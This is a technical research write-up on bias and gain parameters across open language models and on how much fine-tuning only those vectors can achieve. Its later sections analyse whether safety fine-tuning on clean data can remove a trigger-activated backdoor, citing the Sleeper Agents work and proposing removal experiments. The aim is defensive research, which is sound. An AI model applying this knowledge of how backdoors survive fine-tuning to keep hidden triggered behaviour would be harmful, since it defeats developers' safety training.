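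Gains and biases can move much further when they are the only parameters being trained. In *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Qi, Ruan and colleagues trained only the LayerNorm parameters of BERT-large, an older 24-layer model, and measured how far those parameters moved on five language tasks. They changed most in layers 15 to 24, where the gains changed more than the biases. The researchers warn that a larger change doesn't make the gains more important.

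Their learning rates were 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0002, which is 20 to 1,000 times the 0.00001 used in the examples above. At 0.01, a hundred steps in one direction would move a gain by 1, enough to zero a coordinate or double it. These results therefore show where LayerNorm parameters move with the weights frozen, but are a poor guide to how far they move when the weights are trained too.

Among the three tasks with two possible answers, the parameters moved furthest on the largest dataset (67,349 examples) and least on the smallest (250). Qi and colleagues suggest that more varied data require larger changes. But if they used Adam, which has a fixed step size, or a similar optimiser, the parameters may have moved further simply because they took more steps. With their batch sizes, one pass takes about 263 steps on the largest dataset and eight on the smallest.

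## Which language models have biases and trainable gains?

BERT, whose LayerNorm parameters Qi and colleagues trained, has a bias in every linear layer and both a gain and a bias in every LayerNorm. Most open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) released since 2023 have only the gains. Fine-tuning such a model cannot update a bias, so the updates reach a trigger input only through the weights and gains. Exceptions include OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which appear to have biases throughout, and the first OLMo model, which had neither biases nor trainable gains.

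### The settings model by model

*OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) presents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and compares its settings with those of four others of similar size. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) compares the code of five models with Llama's in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which holds reference code for many open models. The table combines these comparisons with developers' technical reports. "Yes?" and "no?" mark probable but unconfirmed settings, and "?" alone marks settings that are unconfirmed either way.

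| Model | Attention biases | Feed-forward biases | Normalisation | Trainable gain | Normalisation bias | Gains on queries and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | yes | yes | LayerNorm | yes | yes | no |
| GPT-2 | yes | yes | LayerNorm | yes | yes | no |
| OPT, Pythia | yes? | yes? | LayerNorm? | yes? | yes? | no? |
| PaLM 8B | no | no | LayerNorm | yes | no | no? |
| Falcon 7B | no | no | LayerNorm | yes | yes | no? |
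| Llama 1 to 3, Mistral 7B | no | no | RMSNorm | yes | no | no |
| Gemma | no | no | RMSNorm | yes | no | no |
| Gemma 2 | no | no | RMSNorm, before and after each sublayer | yes | no | no? |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5 | queries, keys and values only | no | RMSNorm | yes | no | no |
| Qwen3 | no | no | RMSNorm | yes | no | yes |
| Qwen3.5 | ? | ? | RMSNorm | yes? | no? | ? |
| OLMo | no | no | LayerNorm | no | no | no |
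| OLMo 2 | no | no | RMSNorm, after each sublayer | yes | no | yes |
| OLMo 3 | no? | no? | RMSNorm, after each sublayer | yes? | no? | yes |
| gpt-oss | yes? | yes? | RMSNorm? | yes? | no? | no? |
| DeepSeek-V4 | no? | ? | RMSNorm | yes | no? | yes? |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, MiMo-V2.6, Mistral Large 4 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The PaLM entry requires some interpretation because Groeneveld and colleagues list its LayerNorm as having trainable parameters but the model as having no biases. This presumably means that the LayerNorm has a gain but no bias. The Gemma 2 entry comes from *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), which studied 18 models and excluded the two Gemma 2 models from its bias training because they have no biases.

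Many other open models probably resemble Llama. Türkoğlu counted 47 architectures in the library that reuse at least one of Llama's core blocks: attention, feed-forward or the decoder layer that combines them. Of the 48 language-model architectures added to the library in 2025, 39 took at least two of the three blocks from another model. This is partly because the library's maintainers began writing the code for new models as edits of older models' code in about 2024. Models that share code can still differ in their biases, because a setting in the configuration file for Llama and Qwen3 determines whether the query and key layers have them.

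The developers of closed models such as Claude and Gemini do not disclose any of these settings.

### Why developers dropped biases

Developers usually say that they leave out biases to make training more stable. In large training runs, the loss sometimes jumps suddenly, which can waste days of computation. PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, had no biases, and its developers reported that removing them made training more stable, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). Groeneveld and colleagues give the same reason for OLMo and cite PaLM and Llama as precedents. However, *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on the first Llama model, lists three main differences from the original transformer: the position and type of the normalisation, the nonlinear function in the MLP and the encoding of token positions. The list does not include the removal of biases. Llama is therefore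 a precedent for leaving biases out, but it gives little independent support for the claim that this makes training more stable.

*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) describes a set of reference models that follow the Llama design but have biases in all linear layers. Its developers restored the biases because removing them made performance worse in tests with 1.3 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens. This result makes it less likely that biases are useless. It is compatible with PaLM's experience, since a small model might benefit from biases while a much larger one trains more steadily without them.

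Few technical reports test such choices in isolation. Türkoğlu examined 40 reports and found 73 claims that some part of the architecture or training was new. Only 19 of these claims came with a comparison that changed that part and kept the model size, data and number of training tokens the same. Another 20 came with a comparison that changed other things too, and 34 came with none. These figures show how often developers adopt a design without establishing what each part contributes, but they do not measure the evidence for dropping biases, which was no longer new by the time most of these models appeared.

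A model may also lose little by dropping its biases because the weights on nearly constant activations can act as biases, as described earlier.

The biases in LayerNorm disappeared for a different reason. Developers switched to RMSNorm, which usually has no bias, mainly for its speed. Guo and colleagues cite the original RMSNorm experiments, in which running time fell by 7 to 64% depending on the model. *LLaMA* gives training stability as the reason for normalising each sublayer's input, which it does with RMSNorm.

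There was evidence before this change that language models could work without LayerNorm's gain and bias. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) removed both without losing performance on six of eight datasets. On the other two, English-to-Vietnamese translation and Wikipedia text, the version with gains and biases had a lower training loss but a higher loss on held-out data. The paper suggests that these parameters overfit because the model learns them from the training set and applies them regardless of the test data. Updates to these parameters also reach a trigger input because the model applies them to every input.

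### Qwen exchanged biases for gains

Alibaba's Qwen2 models follow Llama's design, except that they have biases on their queries, keys and values. Alibaba probably added these to improve performance on long texts, since query and key biases had helped there in Su's experiments, described earlier, though not consistently.

Qwen3's developers removed these biases and normalised the queries and keys instead. Their technical report, which Türkoğlu quotes, says they introduced this normalisation "to ensure stable training". In the library, the change from Llama adds two lines and alters two, not counting an optional feature that is off by default.

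The change also reduced the number of trainable vector parameters in attention. In Qwen3, all the query heads in a layer share one gain vector, and all the key heads share another. Each vector has one gain per head coordinate, so a layer with heads 128 coordinates wide has 256 gains. With Qwen2-style biases instead, a layer with 32 query heads, eight key heads and eight value heads of the same width would have 4,096 query biases, 1,024 key biases and 1,024 value biases, or 6,144 in total. Fine-tuning Qwen3 can rescale its queries and keys on a trigger input, but it cannot add a constant vector to them through a bias as it could in Qwen2.

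Qwen3.5 changed attention more thoroughly. *ArchSpace* (2026), which uses the Qwen3.5 design as a baseline, describes a repeating pattern of three layers of Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention, followed by one layer of full attention. Only the full-attention layers use softmax attention, so even if the model had query, key and value biases, the earlier results on them would not apply to the other three quarters of its layers.

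### OLMo added gains and never had biases

The first OLMo model used LayerNorm without a gain or a bias. Groeneveld and colleagues believed this was the safest option, and it was also faster than the alternatives they considered. The linear layers had no biases either, so every trainable parameter in the model was part of a matrix.

The same institute reversed its decision on gains for the mixture-of-experts model described in *OLMoE* (2024). Its developers found that RMSNorm with trainable gains performed better than LayerNorm without them, although it slowed training by 15%. They attribute the improvement to the gradients, which had many spikes with the old setup. The developers changed the type of normalisation and added gains at the same time, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the gains.

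OLMoE's developers also applied weight decay to the gains, contrary to common practice, because doing so gave slightly better results. If fine-tuning keeps this setting, the effects of decay on gains described earlier apply to OLMoE.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compares three versions of OLMo, none of which has biases. OLMo 2 introduced RMSNorm with gains to the main series, placed it after each attention layer and MLP instead of before, and normalised the queries and keys. The developers made these changes after experiments showed that they stabilised training. According to *ArchSpace*, OLMo 3 also normalises queries and keys and has the same RMSNorm placement.

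### Small trainable vectors in DeepSeek-V4 and other recent models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models, one with 1.6 trillion parameters and one with 284 billion. In the published equations, their attention layers multiply activations by matrices without adding a bias. Their RMSNorms have trainable gains. The models also have three kinds of small trainable parameters that do not fit the columns of the table.

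The first are the static biases in DeepSeek-V4's replacement for the ordinary running vector h. The model keeps several versions of h side by side. Each sublayer reads a weighted mixture of them, and other weights determine how it adds its output back to each version. The model calculates these weights from the current activation, adds a trainable static bias, and then limits their range. An update to a static bias alters the calculation for every token. Because the weights multiply the versions of h and the sublayer's output, the update strengthens or weakens what is already there, which is closer to the effect of a gain update than to adding a fixed vector to h.

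To save memory, the attention layers compress the text by merging groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries, each a weighted average of its group. Positional biases raise or lower the weight of each position in a group, so updating them changes how much each token contributes to an entry, including tokens that contain a trigger.

The third kind, the sink logit, is one number per attention head. The model exponentiates it and adds the result to the softmax denominator, as in gpt-oss. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores of 0 and its sink logit is also 0. Each token gets a weight of a third, for a total of 0.67. If training raises the sink logit to 1, the total falls to 0.42. The same change has less effect if a trigger token has a very high score. If that token scores 6 and the other scores 0, the total falls only from 0.998 to 0.993.

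DeepSeek trained most of the matrices in these models with Muon, but used AdamW for the gains, the static biases, the token embeddings and the final prediction matrix. If fine-tuning divides the parameters in the same way, the gains and static biases are among the few parameters to which the span rule does not apply. If a developer instead fine-tunes the released model with AdamW throughout, the rule does not apply to the other parameters either. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that keeps a variant of the same multi-version design, so it probably keeps the static biases too.

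Developers still disagree about normalising queries and keys. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that the larger of its two models normalises them and the smaller does not, and lists DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as models without this normalisation. The successor to GLM-4.5, described in *GLM-5* (2026), switched to attention with compressed keys and values. Its developers kept the attention scores stable with a modified version of Muon that lets the weights of different heads change at different scales. It is unconfirmed whether GLM-5.3 has any gains on its queries and keys.

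Some recent models also make the scaling after normalisation depend on the input. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with a gate immediately after each RMSNorm, which its developers added to limit extreme activations and stabilise training. Unlike a gain, a gate calculates its multiplier from the activation, so a fine-tuning update to the gate could have a different effect on a trigger token than on the training tokens. The previous model, A.X K1, had extra normalisations around its attention layers and MLPs, somewhat like Gemma, but the developers removed them as redundant.

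### Router biases follow a balancing rule

Several mixture-of-experts models have a second kind of bias, which is not trained on the loss. Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others poorly trained. DeepSeek-V3 addresses this by giving each expert a bias that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After each training step, a fixed rule lowers the bias of each expert that received too many tokens and raises it for each that received too few. DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-4.5 also use this method, which DeepSeek calls auxiliary-loss-free balancing.

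Suppose the router scores one expert at 0.50 and another at 0.49 for some token and can choose only one. The first expert is overloaded and the second underused, so the rule lowers the first expert's bias and raises the second's by 0.001 per step. After six steps, the scores for selection are 0.494 and 0.496, and the router chooses the second expert. The bias affects only this choice, and the model still uses the original score to weight the chosen expert's output.

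A change to a router bias applies to every token, including those in a trigger input, so it can send a trigger token to a different expert. But the rule that adjusts the bias uses the number of tokens each expert receives, not an error signal, so it would make the same adjustment whether the model's answers were safe or harmful. If safety fine-tuning consists mostly of coding prompts, it might overload the experts that handle code, and the resulting bias changes might send some tokens of a trigger prompt to other experts. This could disrupt a backdoor by accident, but it could equally leave the backdoor intact or send more tokens to the experts that carry it out. If the fine-tuning code switches the rule off, the router biases do not change.

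DeepSeek-V4's first few mixture-of-experts layers choose experts by a fixed formula based on the token's identity, not by score, so no update to a router, by gradient or by rule, can change which experts handle a given trigger word in those layers. The model also has a small additional loss that discourages extreme imbalance within a single text, and its gradients train the router's weights in the usual way.

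### Counting the parameters

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, according to the figures in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Each block has two RMSNorms, and one more follows the last block. The number of gains is therefore

(2 × 32 + 1) × 4,096 = 266,240

This is about 0.003% of the model's 8 billion parameters.

Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) report in *BitFit* that biases make up 0.09% of the parameters in BERT-base and 0.08% in BERT-large. Going by their equations, each block of a model of width d has 11d biases: 3d for the queries, keys and values, d for the attention output, 4d for the MLP's hidden layer, d for its output and 2d in the two LayerNorms. BERT-large has 24 blocks of width 1,024, so it has 270,336 biases, not counting a few outside the blocks.

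| Model | Vectors counted | Number | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | biases | about 270,000 | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | gains | 266,240 | 0.003% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, if it had Qwen2-style biases | biases | 196,608 | 0.002% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | gains | 4,145,152 | 0.001% |

BERT-large has almost exactly as many biases as Llama 3.1 8B has gains, but they make up a share of its parameters about 25 times as large, because the Llama model has about 24 times as many parameters in total. The share is smaller still in Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 blocks and a width of 16,384. Doubling a model's width doubles its gains but roughly quadruples the weights in each block, so vectors make up a smaller share of larger models.

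Gains and biases outside the experts act on every token, so their share of the parameters is a poor guide to their effect. That share does matter for how much fine-tuning can achieve by training only these vectors. A result from BERT, which has biases in every linear layer, might not hold for a Llama model that has only gains.

### Which architectures the backdoor experiments used

Anthropic has not published the architecture of its models in the "Sleeper Agents" experiments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether safety fine-tuning updated any biases in those models, or whether such updates contributed to the difference between the small and large ones.

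The later replication used two Llama models, which have gains but no biases. It can show how well a backdoor survives updates to weights and gains, but not whether updating biases would have made the backdoor easier to remove. Experiments that fine-tune Llama with LoRA show even less about the effects of updating biases and gains, because LoRA's usual settings freeze the gains. *Fine-Pruning* and *BAN* studied classifiers rather than models that write text.

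Researchers would need a backdoored version of a model with biases to test them directly. GPT-2 has biases, and Pythia and gpt-oss probably do too. Researchers could then fine-tune two copies of the backdoored model on clean inputs, one with its biases frozen and one with them trainable. Qwen2.5 would allow only a partial test, because it has no biases in its MLPs.

The first OLMo model has no biases or trainable gains, so it would be a useful control. If fine-tuning it on clean inputs removed a backdoor, biases and gains could not explain the removal.

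Researchers can also add biases to a model that lacks them. *BEFT* (2025) added them to the queries, keys or values of Llama 2 7B before fine-tuning. If the new biases start at zero, adding them doesn't change the model's outputs or remove any backdoor. Researchers could therefore compare the same backdoored Llama model with and without trainable biases.

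## What can a model learn when only biases or gains are trained?

Researchers have fine-tuned language models by training only the biases, the normalisation parameters or a set of added constant shifts. These make up less than 0.1% of the parameters, yet the resulting models often score within a few points of fully fine-tuned ones. However, most of the successful experiments used learning rates 2 to 1,000 times as high as those for full fine-tuning, and the rest of the model was frozen, so biases and gains may do much less in an ordinary run.

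### Biases and LayerNorms in BERT

Ben-Zaken and colleagues introduced a form of bias-only fine-tuning called BitFit. They trained BERT's biases and a small classifier on top of the model, and froze the weight matrices and gains. They tested it on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. With BERT-large, BitFit averaged 84.2 on the validation data, against 84.1 for full fine-tuning. On the test data it averaged 80.9, while earlier studies had reported 81.5 and 81.8 for full fine-tuning.

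BitFit did best relative to full fine-tuning when there was little training data. On a task with 3,700 examples, BitFit scored 91.7 and full fine-tuning scored 90.7, but on one with 364,000, BitFit scored 85.4 and full fine-tuning 87.5. The same trend held when BERT-base was trained on different-sized subsets of a single question-answering dataset.

Much of the improvement from BitFit doesn't depend on choosing biases in particular. In BERT-base, training the classifier alone gave an average score of 62.1, and BitFit raised this to 82.4. Training the same number of parameters, picked at random from the whole model, raised it to 78.5, about four fifths of the improvement. Biases still did better than random parameters on every task.

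ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, repeated the comparison on BERT-large and added a smaller set of parameters. Their count of 51,202 matches the gains and biases of the LayerNorm after the MLP in each block, plus a 2,050-parameter classifier. The table gives each method's average across their nine GLUE scores.

| Parameters trained | Number | Learning rates tried | Validation | Test |
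|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 333,581,314 | 0.00001 to 0.00005 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| Biases (BitFit) | 274,434 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 84.2 | 79.9 |
| One LayerNorm per block | 51,202 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| Random selection | 51,202 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 80.0 | 75.7 |

ValizadehAslani and Liang found no statistically significant difference between BitFit and LayerNorm training. But they didn't account for which task each score came from in their test, and scores vary far more between tasks than between these two methods. BitFit was ahead on seven of the nine validation scores and eight of the nine test scores, so it probably has a small advantage.

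Qi and colleagues found the opposite order. On eight tasks with BERT-large, LayerNorm training averaged 76.1, BitFit 74.8 and full fine-tuning 79.9. They tried learning rates of up to 0.01 for LayerNorm training but only up to 0.001 for the other methods, which may have favoured LayerNorm training. But LayerNorm training also beat BitFit in GPT-2 medium, where every method used a learning rate of 0.0002. On dialogue summarisation, scored by word overlap with a reference summary, LayerNorm training reached 42.8, BitFit 39.3 and full fine-tuning 44.7.

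Some biases are more useful to train than others. In BERT-base, Ben-Zaken and colleagues got an average score of 81.1 by training only the query biases and those of the MLP's hidden layer, which make up about half of all the biases. The key biases did not change during training, as expected, since they cannot affect the output. *BEFT* compares query, key and value biases in models of 110 million to 6.7 billion parameters and finds that value biases generally work best when data are scarce.

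### The effect of higher learning rates

At the learning rates in the table, Adam could move a bias or gain 2 to 100 times as far per step as in full fine-tuning. Ben-Zaken and colleagues used the same two ranges, and chose the higher one for biases because training at lower rates took a very long time to converge on some tasks. At the rates used for full fine-tuning, training only the biases would probably achieve much less in the same number of steps.

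In full fine-tuning, the weights also train and can correct the same errors, which leaves less for the biases to correct. One could measure the contribution of biases and gains more directly by resetting them to their original values in a fully fine-tuned model and seeing how much performance drops.

The higher learning rates don't fully explain why so few parameters are enough, because randomly selected parameters did worse in ValizadehAslani and Liang's experiment with the same range of rates. The results are good evidence that shifting and rescaling activations can adapt a pretrained model to a new task. Ben-Zaken and colleagues see them as support for the idea that fine-tuning mostly exposes knowledge the model already has.

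### Constant shifts in reinforcement learning

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on mathematical reasoning in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They froze four models and added one trainable vector, initially zero, to the running vector h at the end of each block. Each added vector has exactly the same effect as a bias on the last linear layer of the block's MLP, although it is not one of the model's own biases. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 32 vectors contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.0016% of the model's parameters.

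The team trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer in the required format. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder problems. Each score is for a model trained on problems from the same dataset.

| Model | Learning rate, vectors / all weights | GSM8K before | GSM8K, vectors / all weights | MATH before | MATH, vectors / all weights |
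|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0001 / 0.00002 | 0.6 | 73.8 / 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.0005 / 0.00002 | 29.3 | 79.9 / 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 / 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0005 / 0.000009 | 1.1 | 70.4 / 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 / 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.0005 / 0.0000005 | 66.0 | 87.2 / 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 / 52.4 |

The vectors recovered most of the improvement in every case. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models already had the necessary skills and that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens them. The near-zero scores before training probably make the models seem to have learnt more than they did, since a correct answer in the wrong format earned nothing. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH may also have been poorly configured, since both the vectors and a small LoRA beat it. The team acknowledges trying only a narrow range of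 training settings.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used larger Qwen models and six mathematics tests. Training vectors raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 14.3 to 42.9, compared with 43.8 for full fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 11.7 to 25.8, compared with 26.4. These scores come from sampling each token from the model's probabilities. When the untrained models always picked the most likely token instead, Qwen scored 24.8 and Llama 21.5. Less random token choice could therefore account for about 70% of Llama's gain from vectors and over a third of Qwen's.

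### How a constant shift has different effects

The follow-up also trained a vector at one layer at a time to find out how the shifts work. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer raised the average from 14.3 to 29.4. It mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without training, gave about three quarters of that improvement.

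The model added this vector at every token, but it mostly affected the first token of the answer, because the same increase in a token's score changes its probability most when the token is already plausible. For example, adding 2 to the score for "To" before the softmax raises its probability from 20% to 65%, but from 0.01% to only 0.07%.

Later layers also turn a constant shift from an earlier layer into changes that differ partly between inputs. Sinii and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the change that a vector caused in each token's activation and the average change over all tokens. The similarity was at least 0.8 one layer later. It then fell, though it stayed above 0.3, and rose again in the late layers.

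At the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model, the vector worked mainly through the MLP and the final token scores. Its effect through attention came almost entirely from the values of one head, and changing the queries or keys made little difference. Like the effect of a value bias, this effect doesn't depend on the attention weights, so training a vector placed after attention gave the same accuracy.

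### Training gains alone

The results with LayerNorm don't isolate the effect of training gains, because LayerNorm also has biases. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, which compares more than 12 fine-tuning methods using reinforcement learning on mathematics. One method trains only the normalisation parameters. The main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, uses RMSNorm, which has no biases, so this method presumably trained only gains. The normalisation parameters made up 0.0035% of the model's parameters.

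Training only the gains raised the average score from 40.5 to 41.8, about 30% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, which reached 44.9. LoRA reached 42.5. Yin and colleagues conclude that training only scaling vectors leaves too little capacity to learn complex reasoning.

That conclusion may be too strong, because every method in the main comparison used a learning rate of 0.00001. At that rate, Adam would move a gain by only about 0.01 over the 1,024 training steps. The successful experiments with constant shifts used rates 10 to 50 times as high. Testing whether gains are less capable than shifts would require training both on the same model, with the best learning rate for each.

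Constant shifts may also suit reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that training only steering vectors with reinforcement learning improved the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium more than ordinary reinforcement learning had improved either of two models. When the researchers tried to reproduce the changes from a supervised method, a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more of the improvement than the vectors did. They could not detect such a difference for reinforcement learning.

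### Weight updates and activation shifts

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive when a change to an activation can replace a change to the weights. They consider the kind of MLP in most current language models:

MLP(h) = W₃(φ(W₁h) ⊙ W₂h)

Here φ is a nonlinear function such as SiLU. Adding Δh to the MLP's input changes W₁h by W₁Δh and W₂h by W₂Δh. Fine-tuning the first two matrices changes the same quantities by ΔW₁h and ΔW₂h. To a first approximation, the two methods therefore have the same effect if

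W₁Δh = ΔW₁h and W₂Δh = ΔW₂h

If Δh is constant across inputs, both conditions can hold on every input only if ΔW₁h and ΔW₂h are each constant too. This is roughly true of the part of a weight update that acts on the mean activation, but not of the rest.

Fine-tuning W₃ adds another term, which a shift at the MLP's input doesn't reproduce. Adila and colleagues therefore change the activation after the block has added the MLP's output to the running vector. Their main method uses small trained matrices, so the change depends on the input. They also tested a version with one constant vector per layer, and chose the best of five learning rates for each method.

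Across six tasks, the constant vectors averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. On a yes-or-no reading test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.7 with the vectors and 91.6 with full fine-tuning, but on GSM8K it scored 39.7 with the vectors and 44.0 with full fine-tuning. The largest gap was for Qwen3 4B on ListOps, which tests the evaluation of long nested lists of operations. It scored 65.3 with the vectors and 77.1 with full fine-tuning. Constant shifts seem to work less well when the right change depends heavily on the input.

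Adila and colleagues also prove that weight updates and activation changes can express different functions. In a simple version of their example, a block outputs x + ReLU(x) for an input number x. Fine-tuning can change the weight on the ReLU from 1 to another value α, but it can't change the x that bypasses the MLP. Their form of steering multiplies the whole output by a number β, so it can't change the two parts separately. The table also includes a constant shift c for comparison.

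| Change | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 |
| Weight on the ReLU becomes α | 1 + α | −1 |
| Output multiplied by β | 2β | −β |
| Constant c added | 2 + c | −1 + c |
| Weight becomes α, then output multiplied by β | β(1 + α) | −β |

Fine-tuning this weight cannot change the output for −1, because the ReLU is zero there. Multiplying the output by a constant preserves the ratio between the two outputs, and adding a constant preserves their difference. Combining the weight change with either multiplication or addition can produce almost any pair of outputs.

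Adila and colleagues found that training weight updates and activation changes together brought little benefit at first. The two learnt much the same directions early in training, and the researchers had to make them learn different ones to get more from the combination. This result concerns the matrices they trained, but biases in a full fine-tuning run may similarly duplicate some of what the weights learn.

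### What the expressivity theorems prove

Some theorems seem to promise far more than these experiments achieved. Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, prove that one can turn a random network into an exact copy of any given ReLU network by setting only its normalisation gains and biases. Their main theorem has these conditions:

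- The network to be copied has l layers of width d, and its weight matrices have a norm of at most 1.
- The random network has 2l layers, whose widths alternate between d² and d.
- The inputs have a length of at most 1.
- The normalisation divides by constants, as batch normalisation does after training, unlike LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

Under these conditions, suitable gains and biases exist with probability 1. But to copy a network 4,096 wide, the random network needs layers about 16.8 million wide. Each of these layers has one gain for every weight in the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix it helps to copy. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a few gains can replace many weights, and the 266,240 gains in Llama 3.1 8B are far too few for this construction. Giannou and colleagues also prove a version for networks with skip connections. These networks can be as narrow as the original but need d + 1 layers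 for each layer they copy.

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, prove a similar result for biases. They take a network with one hidden layer, draw all its weights at random from a fixed range and train only the hidden biases. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, any permitted error and any permitted chance of failure, there is a width at which some choice of biases approximates the function within those limits. The result requires an activation function that is exactly zero below some threshold, which includes ReLU but not SiLU.

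The proof uses biases to select neurons from a random layer. A wide enough layer almost certainly contains neurons close to those needed for the function, and strongly negative biases turn off the rest. Williams and colleagues describe this as a statement of existence because the proof uses enormous widths.

Much smaller networks worked in their experiments. They trained a network with 32,000 hidden neurons on seven image-classification tasks, keeping the same random weights and learning a separate set of biases for each task. On most tasks, it performed about as well as a fully trained network of the same size, with 32,000 trained parameters instead of about 25 million. However, the network was trained on examples of everything it had to classify.

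### Why clean data may not lead to the right setting

Both theorems show that, given a target function defined on every input, some setting of the parameters reproduces or approximates it. The target could be a version of a model without its backdoor, so a wide enough network that meets the conditions has a setting of the biases that removes the backdoor. However, clean training data specify the target only on clean inputs, and many settings that agree on those inputs behave differently on trigger inputs.

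Suppose the block from the last example has a trainable weight α and a trainable constant c, so that it outputs x + α·ReLU(x) + c. The clean input is 1, the trigger input is −1, and an output of 0 on the trigger would be harmless. At the start, α is 1 and c is 0, so the block outputs 2 on the clean input and −1 on the trigger. Setting α to 0 and c to 1 would keep the clean output at 2 and bring the trigger output to 0. But if 2 is already the right answer on the clean input, the gradient on that input is zero, and training on it changes nothing.

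If the target output for the clean examples is instead 3, plain gradient descent raises α and c by 0.5 each, because both have the same effect on the clean output. The trigger output moves from −1 to −0.5, whereas training c alone would move it to 0. If the target is 1, training both parameters moves the trigger output to −1.5 and training c alone moves it to −2, both further from the harmless value. In both cases, training c alone doubles the change in the trigger output, but the clean examples determine the direction of that change.

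## Can a shift applied to every input switch off a behaviour that needs a trigger?

A shift applied to every input can switch off a triggered behaviour if it is large enough and points the right way, but fine-tuning on clean inputs does little to move a bias that far. Even a tiny bias update reaches inputs that contain the trigger, but it removes the behaviour only if it pushes some later step of the computation past the point where the behaviour stops. In experiments on backdoored models, constant shifts have turned hidden behaviours on and partly off, though the researchers usually needed examples of the trigger to find the right shift.

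### Why the gap between clean and trigger inputs survives

A constant shift moves a layer's activations equally on clean and trigger prompts, so the gap between them stays the same. If the rest of the model were linear, a shift that stopped it from writing insecure code on the trigger prompt would change its output on the clean prompt by the same amount.

Real models contain thresholds, so a shift applied to every input can switch off a triggered behaviour without changing clean answers. Suppose a later neuron fires only when its score is above 0, and the score is −4 on clean inputs and +6 on trigger inputs. A shift of −7 moves the scores to −11 and −1. The gap is still 10, but the neuron no longer fires on trigger inputs, and clean answers don't change because it wasn't firing on clean inputs before. A shift of −5 is too small, because it lowers the trigger score only to +1 and the neuron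 still fires. If the neuron also fires at a score of +2 on some clean prompts whose answers depend on it, the −7 shift stops it from firing there too.

A very large shift can also shrink the gap itself if a normalisation follows. Take an activation of length 10 that includes a trigger component of length 5. Adding a constant of length 100 at right angles to the activation makes it about ten times as long, so after normalisation the trigger component is about a tenth of what it would have been without the shift. The rest of the original activation shrinks by the same factor, which would probably ruin the model's answers.

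A gain multiplies the gap between triggered and clean inputs, so setting the right gain to 0 could remove it. But training on clean inputs does not change the gain of a coordinate that is zero on all of them.

### A behaviour that fires with a given probability

To see how hard clean data push, suppose a behaviour fires with probability

sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where the score s is again −4 on clean inputs and +6 on trigger inputs. The behaviour then fires 1.8% of the time on clean inputs and 99.75% of the time on trigger inputs. The only trainable parameter is a bias b, which starts at 0 and is added to both scores. Training uses clean inputs and the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of firing.

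The gradient of this loss with respect to b is p itself. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step of gradient descent therefore lowers the bias by only 0.0018. As the bias falls, p falls too and the steps get smaller. For very negative scores the sigmoid is close to eˢ, so each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Lowering the bias by D takes about

10 × (D + e⁴⁺ᴰ − e⁴)

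steps. The last column of the table shows steps of a fixed size of 0.1 that use only the sign of the gradient, an idealised version of Adam.

| Bias lowered by | Fires on clean inputs | Fires on trigger inputs | Gradient descent steps | Sign steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 99.75% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67% | 99.3% | about 950 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.09% | 95.3% | about 10,000 | 30 |
| 6 | 0.005% | 50% | about 220,000 | 60 |
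| 10 | 0.00008% | 1.8% | about 12 million | 100 |

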